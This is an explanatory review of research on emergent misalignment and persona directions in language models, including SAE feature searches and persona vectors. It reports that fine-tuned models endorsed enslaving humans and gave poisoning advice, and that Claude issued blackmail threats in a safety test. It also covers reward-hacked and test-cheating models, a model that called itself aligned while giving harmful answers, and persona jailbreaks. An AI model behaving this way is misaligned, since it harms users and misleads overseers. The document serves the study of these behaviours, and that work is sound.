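# Misaligned persona features and whether a model's self-description acts through them

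## The claimed link between self-description and behavior

A persona direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that grows stronger when the model writes as a particular kind of character. Since 2025, researchers have found such patterns for toxic and malicious characters, and have made models behave worse by strengthening them and better by weakening them. Some AI developers also suspect that describing AI as dangerous may help make it so. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in May 2026 that internet text portraying AI as evil was the original source of blackmail it had seen from Claude in a safety test. Together, these two lines of work suggest that describing AI as dangerous might affect a model's behavior by strengthening a persona direction.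 Testing this takes several separate experiments.

### Models, activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no fixed role. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by reinforcing helpful replies in dialogues. Some developers add a stage between the two, called midtraining. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller dataset, usually for one task.

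For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. The main running record of them is the residual stream, which each layer of the network reads from and adds to. Take that record at one layer as a vector **h** with thousands of entries. A direction is a fixed vector **v** of the same size, scaled to length one, and three operations on it recur in this field:

- The product **h**·**v** measures how strongly the direction is present.
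- Steering replaces **h** with **h** + α**v** while the model runs. A positive α adds the direction and a negative α subtracts it.
- Projecting out replaces **h** with **h** − (**h**·**v**)**v**, which leaves nothing along the direction.

None of these retrains the model. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) likens such a direction to a pattern of brain activity. This is a fair rough comparison, except that in a model an experimenter can set the pattern to any strength and ask the same question again.

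Researchers find directions in two main ways. They can compare a model's activations on two contrasting kinds of text, or they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Researchers name a feature after reading the passages that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

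*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because they hold the same values in both settings. By this definition, a model's nasty answers are evidence of a nasty persona only if they also appear on unrelated questions.

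### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues found this in early 2025, more or less by accident. They had been studying whether models can describe habits learned in fine-tuning. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they put together 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. Nothing in the data labeled the code as insecure. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

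GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also wrote that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. Models trained on only 500 distinct examples showed little of it, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

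A fine-tuned model's misalignment rate, the share of its sampled answers that a second language model, acting as judge, scores as misaligned, depends a good deal on the questions asked. The best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior", as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). On the 48 questions the team had registered beforehand, the rate was 6%. That is still a real effect, because GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never gave such answers. Rates from different question sets or different judges can't be compared. The main follow-up study, from OpenAI, for example, used 44 of the original prompts with a stricter grader.

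Not every model responds to insecure code this way. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two of the 12 met that standard on both training runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Quanta Magazine describes work at Imperial College London in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice produced higher rates of misalignment than insecure code did.

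For the question of self-description, the controls in the original experiment matter more than its misalignment rates. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests, so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as examples for a course on secure coding. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, even though the second trains the model to write the same insecure code. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that an assistant who supplies flawed code to a teacher needs no bad intentions, while one who slips it to an unsuspecting user probably has some.

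Dubiński and colleagues then reran the teaching control. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they put the same questions in a classroom framing ("I'm preparing materials for my class"). Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under both conditions, so the framing alone does not explain the rise. In GPT-4o, the rate with the classroom framing was only 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the innocent explanation in the training data seems to have limited how widely the misbehavior spread without removing it.

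### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the fullest explanation so far of why a model with a habit of writing bad code would also give murder advice. The paper names an idea that Marks and colleagues credit to many earlier writers. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate a wide range of characters, because predicting text well requires modeling the people, fictional figures and AI systems that appear in it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character. Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model, which is something like an author, from the Assistant, which is a character in the author's story.

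On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. If the example pairs a request *x* with a reply *y*, the question is what sort of character would give *y* in response to *x*. In its strictest form the idea is Bayes' rule:

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | character, *x*) × P(character)

A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to add unrequested security holes than a competent and honest one, so training on them makes the model more likely to act as a malicious character, which it then does on every topic. An honest assistant would also write the holes if the user asked for them, so requested holes are not evidence of malice. This matches the teaching control, in which the user requests insecure code and training on it does not produce broad misalignment.

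Some evidence that fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining comes from models' internals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona directions from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still steered the finished assistant, as one would expect if the characters form before the assistant does. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after fine-tuning on bad data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) is harder to explain by selection alone. It found that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters passed the characters' traits to the Assistant, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. It seems unlikely that pretraining had already produced a character with such a quirk, so fine-tuning must construct some traits itself.

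A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *the persona selection model* made a sharper complaint. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, the commenter argued, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed benign, supporters of the theory could have claimed that result too. In the notation above, P(character) is very small for malice, and nobody has measured it. A co-author replied that the security holes in the training examples look deliberate, since they are inserted for no apparent reason, and that he would never have counted a benign outcome as support. He also gave a cleaner example: models fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds began to answer as though it were the nineteenth century. The commenter agreed that this was harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made before the results were known.

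That seems right for emergent misalignment, which the theory fits well but did not predict. The strict Bayesian reading also implies that thousands of examples should make a model settle almost completely on the character that best fits them, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o misbehaved in only a minority of its answers. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict reading is somewhat too strong, and they leave open how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains.

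### A chain of three links

If a model fills in the Assistant's character from evidence, then statements about the Assistant are evidence as well. This is how one gets from insecure code to self-description, and the resulting claim is a chain:

1. A description changes which character the model takes itself to be, that is, whose traits govern its answers when it speaks as itself.
2. The change of character shows up as a change along a persona direction.
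3. The change along the direction changes what the model does.

To show that a description changes the character, an experimenter needs two copies of a model that differ only in the description. The comparison copy receives a benign text of similar length and subject. The effect has to appear in the answers the model gives as itself, and reciting the description does not count.

To test whether the change reaches a persona direction, researchers can compute **h**·**v** in both copies on the same questions, but the result can mislead in two ways. If they found **v** by contrasting "you are evil" with "you are good", a hostile description will raise **h**·**v** almost by construction. A model may also represent a villain without playing one. OpenAI found that its toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so a paragraph about a murderous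 robot could well activate the feature just by being in the prompt. A convincing measurement would use the model's own replies to questions unrelated to the description.

Intervening on a direction is the only way to show that it changes behavior. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this for the toxic persona feature in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Adding the feature to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions of the model suppressed such answers.

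Good evidence for each link separately would not show that a description changes behavior through the direction. The description could raise the direction a little and change behavior by some other path. For example, the model might treat "you are dangerous" as an instruction to act the part. To test whether the direction mediates the effect, let *T* be the rise in the misalignment rate that the description causes, and let *D* be the rise that remains when the direction is held at the level it has without the description. The share of the effect that passes through the direction is (*T* − *D*)/*T*. The test also needs a control, such as the same intervention on a random direction, because changing activations can make a model incoherent, and an incoherent model may score as harmless only because its answers make no sense.

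### How a description reaches a model

Experiments on "describing AI as dangerous" use the phrase for three rather different things.

Some experiments change the text about AI in general that a model is trained on in pretraining or midtraining. This text never mentions the model, so the model would have to connect it to itself once post-training has established that the Assistant is an AI. In a small illustration, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, the stock goal of runaway machines in writing about AI takeover. They also cite *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse.

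Other experiments train the model on statements about a particular assistant, possibly itself. In a 2023 study that Marks and colleagues discuss, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

The last route is the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights and lasts only as long as the conversation. It is the easiest to test but the hardest to interpret, because a description in a prompt is difficult to distinguish from an order. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, treat the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as an explicit request for malicious behavior. A result from one route is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

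On every route, a model can be described as dangerous without adopting the description. The Pangolin model had learned a fact about a named assistant, and the fact governed its behavior once someone told it to be that assistant. In the same way, a model could learn that people call it dangerous and store this as a fact about what people say.

A model can also adopt a persona without being trained on a description of it. The insecure-code training data contained no statements about the model's character, but when Betley and colleagues asked the trained GPT-4o to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100. A model can also behave harmfully without describing itself as harmful. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code, then asked it whether it more closely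 resembled a described aligned AI system or a described misaligned one. It chose the aligned system in every trial, although it produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% of their test questions.

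## Finding persona features by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Training a model to write insecure code also led it to give advice to poison a husband, though the two have little in common. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model represents the training task more broadly than as "write insecure code". They looked for that representation by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI released their study in June 2025, and it was published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Two other teams have run similar searches on smaller models with public weights.

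### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A single number in the residual stream rarely means anything a person could name. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them. An SAE tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score for the current token, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

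**h** ≈ **b** + a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + … + aₙ**v**ₙ

Here **b** is a fixed offset, **v**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and aᵢ is its activation, which is zero for all but *k* features. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to bring the sum as close to **h** as possible. No one specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. Because only *k* features can be active per token, the SAE reconstructs **h** best when each direction captures something that recurs across many texts.

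OpenAI's SAE has about 2.1 million features and uses 64 of them per token. Wang and colleagues trained it at the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, on about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They then applied the same SAE to the chat model and its fine-tuned copies. This makes the copies easy to compare, but the SAE has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning creates. If an assistant acquires wholly new traits in fine-tuning, as *Story Imprinting* suggests it sometimes does, the method would show them as mixtures of older features or miss them.

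### Which kinds of training produced misaligned models

Wang and colleagues needed misaligned models for the comparison, so they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user gets nosebleeds after sitting in a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, while the subtly wrong one recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand.

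Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than fine-tuning on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers had no such effect. Results were similar for a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the misalignment was not just a result of the model losing learned refusals. Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share had to reach three quarters.

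Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. In this training, the model wrote its own answers instead of learning from examples, and a second model gave higher scores to insecure code or to inaccurate health, legal or car advice. Misalignment grew in several of these runs and was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. One run, on health advice, collapsed before the model learned to earn high scores.

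This result addresses the reasonable objection that the fine-tuning data might have conveyed a malicious attitude as well as errors, since a model instructed to give bad answers wrote it. A reward is a single number per answer, so it has far less capacity to convey such an attitude. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the o3-mini models named a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning, but the feature search used only GPT-4o.

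Flawed data did not always have this effect. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human mistakes, including wrong math solutions and vulnerable code from public repositories. Those models gave noticeable numbers of misaligned answers only when their answers were also becoming incoherent, and fine-tuning on harmless human-written data had nearly the same result. The activation of the toxic persona feature hardly changed.

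### Ranking two million features

The search starts from 44 questions that tend to draw out misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues ran each question through both versions of the model, recorded every feature's activation on every token outside the system prompt, and averaged. With E for the set of questions, |x| for the number of tokens in question x, and aᵢ(xₜ) for the activation of feature *i* on token *t*, the activation shift is:

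Zᵢ = average over x in E of [ (1/|x|) Σₜ aᵢ(xₜ) ]

Δᵢ = Zᵢ(after) − Zᵢ(before)

An invented example has three features and two questions. On the four tokens of question 1, the fine-tuned model's activations for a "villains' speech" feature are 0, 3, 1 and 0. Their average, 1.0, goes into the table, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

| Invented feature | Question 1, before | Question 2, before | Question 1, after | Question 2, after | Shift |
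|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villains' speech | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +1.00 |
| Numbered lists | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.75 |
| Polite explanation | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.75 |

For villains' speech, the average over both questions rises from 0.25 to 1.25, a change of +1.00. In OpenAI's numbering, this feature would be #1 because it rose most, numbered lists would be #2, and polite explanation would be #-1 because it fell most. A high rank is not enough to show that a feature is related to malice. The list feature may rank high simply because the fine-tuned model writes more lists.

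In the real search, Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's shift over nine misaligned models, so that the ranking would not depend on one dataset, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increase. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned behavior. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Finally, they kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

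The toxic persona feature (#10) had the 10th-largest rise, and none of the nine features that rose more reached the final list. Another feature on the list ranked only 573rd. A large rise therefore gets a feature considered, but it is weak evidence that the feature matters.

This procedure has an obvious weakness: it starts with questions already known to bring out the misbehavior. To check how much the results depend on those questions, Wang and colleagues ranked the features again using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone with only the training data could have found all four near the top, although two others of the ten fell outside the top 1,000.

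### What the ten features respond to

Wang and colleagues named the ten features based on passages from web text and a public collection of real chats. They read some of the passages themselves and had a language model summarize others.

| Feature | OpenAI's label | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages recommending reckless or unethical schemes |
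| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reports of someone's sarcastic remarks |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines from fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Mock advice that reverses common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction based on popular franchises |
| #401 | Misc. fiction/narration | A mixture of genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something serious |
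| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflections and dialogue in the first person |

One of the passages that most strongly activate the toxic persona feature is a conversation in which wartime airmen joke about shelling mansions on a mountainside. Within such passages, the feature is often most active on words that aren't offensive in themselves. It seems to track who is speaking over a long stretch of text, and Wang and colleagues found the same for many of the ten features.

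In the chat data, the toxic persona feature is most active on passages that users had marked as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to drop its safety rules. Some jailbreaks give the assistant a new, lawless character to play, while others disguise a harmful request as something else, such as historical research. Wang and colleagues compared the feature's activation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests, using o3-mini to judge which prompts assigned a character. The feature's peak activation is higher on a randomly chosen character-assigning jailbreak than on a random ordinary request 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

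This kind of jailbreak puts a description of the assistant in the prompt, so at least one kind of hostile description increases the feature's activation, though the prompt also includes an instruction to play that part.

Sarcasm features make up much of the rest of the list. In chats, #89, #31 and #55 are most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic, so Wang and colleagues call them sarcastic persona features. Their directions are more similar than those of random features, but still distinct. Which of the ten features become more active also depends on the training data. Obviously wrong advice mainly raised #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice raised the understatement feature, #249. This makes sense, since advice to treat nosebleeds with more time in the sauna sounds like a joke and the aspirin advice doesn't. So "the misaligned persona" in GPT-4o is a family of related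 styles that includes the toxic character.

### Features that weaken

Fine-tuning that strengthens one persona might also weaken another. Tom Dupré la Tour's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, December 2025) used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 features whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. He steered misaligned models with each feature to find which ones restored good behavior. Seven of the ten strongest relate to answering questions, explaining or giving advice. The other three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial paperwork.

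Feature #-1, which fell most of all, also restored good behavior best. Dupré la Tour calls it the assistant persona feature, for these reasons:

- In chats it is most active on the end of the marker that opens each assistant reply, and no other feature in the dictionary is as active there.
- It is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message.
- GPT-5 described answers as clear, neutral and practical when the feature was added, and as creative and whimsical when it was subtracted.
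- When the model answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, #-1 ranked ninth among the features that were more active in the assistant's answers.

The feature's activity on the reply marker is the best of this evidence because it ties the feature to the assistant's turn regardless of topic. But it doesn't quite show that the feature represents a character. In web text, the feature is most active on instructional and explanatory writing, and a feature that marks the start of a helpful explanation would also be active at the start of a reply. Because the SAE comes from the base model, the feature probably had this more general use before post-training made it part of the Assistant. Eight other features also separated the assistant's answers from the user's more sharply than this one did.

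Subtracting these features from a healthy model mostly did little to misalign it, unlike adding the toxic persona feature. OpenAI therefore thinks the misaligned features cause bad behavior and the assistant features protect against it, and speculates that training a model into any new persona suppresses the default one. If so, a description could weaken a model's assistant persona without raising the toxic persona feature (#10), and a study that measured only #10 would miss this effect.

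### The search in open-weight models

Only OpenAI can look inside GPT-4o, so it matters whether others find the same thing elsewhere. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, had begun a similar search before they learned of OpenAI's. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, on bad medical advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used both of these models and added Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The three searches differ in several respects:

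| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi and Chen | Vetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | 2.1 million | About 131,000 | About 131,000; 262,000 for Gemma 3 |
| Misaligned model compared with | The original model | The original model | A model trained on good answers |
| Questions | 44 that tend to bring out misalignment | Medical questions from the fine-tuning data | The same 44 |
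| Tokens | All outside the system prompt | The last one before the reply | All outside the system prompt |

Arditi and Chen subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and looked for the features whose directions were most similar to the difference. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. From the 200 most similar features in each model, they picked ten that seemed relevant. Llama's include features for prompts that order the assistant to be evil, psychological manipulation and scams. Qwen's include features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains such as Sauron.

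The cosines are small, 0.134 at most for Llama. Squaring that figure shows that less than 2% of the shift's squared length lies along the feature, so most of what fine-tuning changed at that point in the prompt lies in other directions. The features are fairly stable across training runs. When a commenter asked whether they would reappear in another run, the team fine-tuned each model with three random seeds. All ten Llama features were in the top 200 every time. Of the Qwen features, five appeared in all three runs and nine in at least two.

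Vetter and colleagues trained models on subtly harmful medical, legal and computer-security answers. Misalignment rates on eight standard questions ranged from 17% to 35%, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on good answers. Between 7% and 27% of the SAE features shifted, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift. The share is low partly because a feature that never activates on the 44 questions cannot shift.

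In all four models, the same kinds of features grew stronger: jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in which the model leaves its assistant role. Features for refusals, crisis support, empathetic language and the assistant's identity grew weaker. These results agree well with both OpenAI studies, across three model families and different SAEs. The agreement on individual features is less independent. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment were already on Arditi and Chen's list, but both teams used the same Llama SAE, which Arditi and Chen had trained.

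### Choices that can mislead

Subtracting the original model's activations captures every change from fine-tuning, including changes that any fine-tuning would cause. In the invented example, suppose a model trained on good advice averages 0.35 for villains' speech, 1.75 for numbered lists and 2.40 for polite explanation. The shifts relative to that model are +0.90, 0 and −1.65, so the list feature, which had ranked second, drops out of the ranking.

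Real features behave this way too. To Arditi and Chen's surprise, many of their misalignment features also grew stronger after training on *good* medical advice, though usually by less. They suggested, with very little confidence, that the original chat model heavily suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. A commenter who had worked on the original insecure-code study thought that narrow fine-tuning may degrade what a model has learned about how an assistant should behave. If either explanation is right, training on a harmless text about AI might also slightly strengthen a "villain" feature.

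Vetter and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the results for a model trained on good answers in the same field, but this hides any rise that both kinds of training share. OpenAI's December post is unclear about which comparison it used. Its method section describes comparing models before and after training, but it later describes #-1 as the feature that fell most between misaligned models and control models.

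Which features are found also depends on the layer. Vetter and colleagues found mostly features for the structure of the prompt in early layers and for the structure of the output in later ones. Persona-like features were clearest in the middle layers. They lacked the resources to search the layers systematically and acknowledge that they may have missed some persona-like features. Arditi and Chen chose their layers by steering features and measuring the effect on 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet containing $500. They point out that a feature that merely makes the model prefer the letter A would also score well on this test.

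The text used to train an SAE may also affect how many relevant features it yields. In Arditi and Chen's tests on Llama, an SAE trained only on pretraining text yielded far fewer relevant features than SAEs trained partly or wholly on chats. OpenAI's SAE was also trained without chat data but still yielded relevant features, perhaps because it was 16 times larger and trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

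Picking features by their labels is the hardest choice to defend. Most of the 200 features that rose most in Vetter and colleagues' models had no apparent connection with alignment. The team read the labels, which were mostly written by language models, and selected between 25 and 39 features per model, giving priority to jailbreaks, harmful content, deception and mockery. This method was bound to favor villainous personas, and a feature with an unremarkable label had little chance of being tested. The labels were informative, since features drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never caused misalignment, but only about a fifth of the selected features caused it.

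Labels can also be too narrow. One Llama feature is highly active on "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, which tell the assistant to do the opposite of what it normally would. The feature is also active on ordinary text about opposites and antonyms, but someone who read only the jailbreaks might label it a rebellion feature.

Wang and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they steered with all 1,000 candidates before interpreting the ten that remained. But their result depends on what they counted as misalignment. They ran a similar search on a GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, using questions about deception, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. Two different features stood out in that search. The first is active on conversations in which one character lies to another, and the second on descriptions of crimes.

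## Finding a persona direction by changing the description of the speaker

A second method needs only the original model, whereas comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires a misaligned one. Researchers describe the speaker in two opposite ways, record the model's activations under each description, and subtract one set from the other. Because this method varies the description of the speaker, it also provides the most direct evidence on whether a description changes a model's internal state.

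### Averaging over two sets of answers

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2025 and called the result a persona vector. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, summarize the recipe. For a trait such as "evil", it uses five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair inducing the trait and the other suppressing it, and 20 questions likely to bring the trait out. The model answers every question under every prompt, which gives 200 answers. For each answer *x*, the researchers average the residual stream at one layer over the answer's tokens, giving **h**(*x*). The persona vector is then:

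**v** = average of **h**(*x*) over answers that show the trait − average of **h**(*x*) over answers that don't

Teams usually have a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100 and discard the unconvincing ones. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5 7B, keeps a pair only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and its opposite scores below 50.

This recipe fails if the model refuses to play the persona. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open models. They couldn't extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write evil answers whenever the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt. So they took the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. At the best setting, the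 original's answers averaged 62 out of 100 for evil. This suggests that the original had a usable direction that its refusals had kept the recipe from finding, though Zeng and colleagues did not compare the result with random vectors.

A subtler problem is that evil answers and harmless answers say different things. As a rough approximation, write **s** for the part of the activations that represents the speaker and **c** for the part that represents the content of the answer. The recipe measures both differences at once:

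**v** ≈ (**s**⁺ − **s**⁻) + (**c**⁺ − **c**⁻)

Advice to keep a stranger's cash differs from advice to return it in content and tone, as well as in who seems to be giving it. Izawa and colleagues found that tone may account for much of the difference. They traced six persona vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B, including evil, humorous and "loser" (a chronically helpless character), largely to the same three attention heads in layer 20. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Steering through these heads mainly changed the style of the answers and had little effect on facts or on following instructions. These results are a good reason to compare any persona direction with style directions, but they don't show that an evil persona is only a style, because the same head could still write one direction for malice and a different one for playfulness.

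### How the "evil" direction forms in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, a team at EPFL adapted the method because base models don't follow system prompts. They described a character called Alex as malicious or kind, then had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They repeated this at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model.

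A working "evil" vector appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and its effect leveled off at about 12 billion tokens. It may have formed even earlier, because the first checkpoints' output was too incoherent for the method to work. With the vector added to the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, the model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by saying that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Without the vector, it wrote that he would be producing things nobody else could. Random vectors of the same strength had almost no effect, and neither did vectors computed after shuffling the labels "evil" and "harmless". A humor vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

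The early "evil" vector had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector at the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. The evil answers also changed, with a judge model classifying more of them as motivated by sadism, or harm done for pleasure, early in training. Sadism also increased in Apertus 8B, the second model the team studied.

These early vectors don't always steer the finished assistant well. In OLMo, the "evil" vector had less effect after the post-training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In Apertus, "evil" vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

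The EPFL team also extracted "evil" from dialogues and from short stories. The cosine similarity between any two of the three resulting vectors was below 0.5, yet each vector made the model's continuations more evil. A description therefore has no single "evil direction" to act on. Zeng and colleagues make the more general point that a vector can change behavior without being the only representation of the trait, or a complete one.

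### Reading one answer behind two descriptions

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed the difference in content by using the same answer on both sides of the comparison. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with no further fine-tuning. For each question, the extraction has four steps:

1. The model answers under a neutral system prompt that asks for a direct, concise reply and does not describe the speaker.
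2. The model reads the question and that answer behind a system prompt that describes the speaker as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance".
3. It reads the same question and answer behind a prompt that describes "a writer who gives carefully cautious and helpful guidance".
4. Nadaf averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts the second average from the first.

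In steps 2 and 3, Nadaf uses teacher forcing, which means supplying the answer instead of having the model write it, and checks that the answer's tokens are identical in both readings. The content term **c**⁺ − **c**⁻ therefore drops out. The method should also work on a model that refuses to write evil answers, because the model doesn't have to write any.

Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Each question had its own variant of the reckless and careful descriptions. The extraction covered 24 of the model's 48 layers, so each domain yielded 12 × 24 = 288 difference vectors, each with 5,120 entries. From these, Nadaf computed the four perpendicular directions that best account for the differences. All combinations of these directions form a four-dimensional subspace of the full 5,120-dimensional space.

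Nadaf used two other contrasts, style and topic, as controls, again with 12 pairs of prompts per domain. The style pairs asked for different kinds of writing, such as formal versus casual or terse versus florid. The topic pairs framed the subject differently.

### How much the subspaces overlap

If recklessness in medicine and recklessness in code have something in common inside the model, their subspaces should point in similar directions. The overlap of two single directions is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Two subspaces with *k* directions each have *k* such angles, and Nadaf takes the average:

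overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / *k*

The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. On average, two random four-dimensional subspaces of this space overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.00078.

Across the six pairs of domains, the persona subspaces overlap by 0.513 on average, 657 times the random level. The overlap is lowest for medicine and code (0.479) and highest for finance and sports (0.545). Including code is important because insecure code was the original cause of emergent misalignment. Nadaf then merged the four persona subspaces into a shared core of eight directions, did the same for style and topic, and measured how much the cores overlap.

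| Contrast | Overlap across domains | Typical angle between domains | Overlap of its core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | About 45° | — |
| Style | 0.801 | About 25° | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | About 50° | 0.097 |
| Random subspaces | 0.0008 | Close to 90° | 0.0016 |

The agreement between domains isn't a coincidence, but the figure of 657 is less impressive than it sounds, because the topic control also reaches more than 580 times the random level and style reaches over 1,000 times. Nadaf attributes the style result to formal and casual writing differing in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code. An earlier version of the extraction exaggerated the overlap by using one formal and casual pair everywhere, but style still had the highest overlap after Nadaf switched to 12 varied pairs. Any contrast that means the same thing in every domain should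 therefore produce high overlap.

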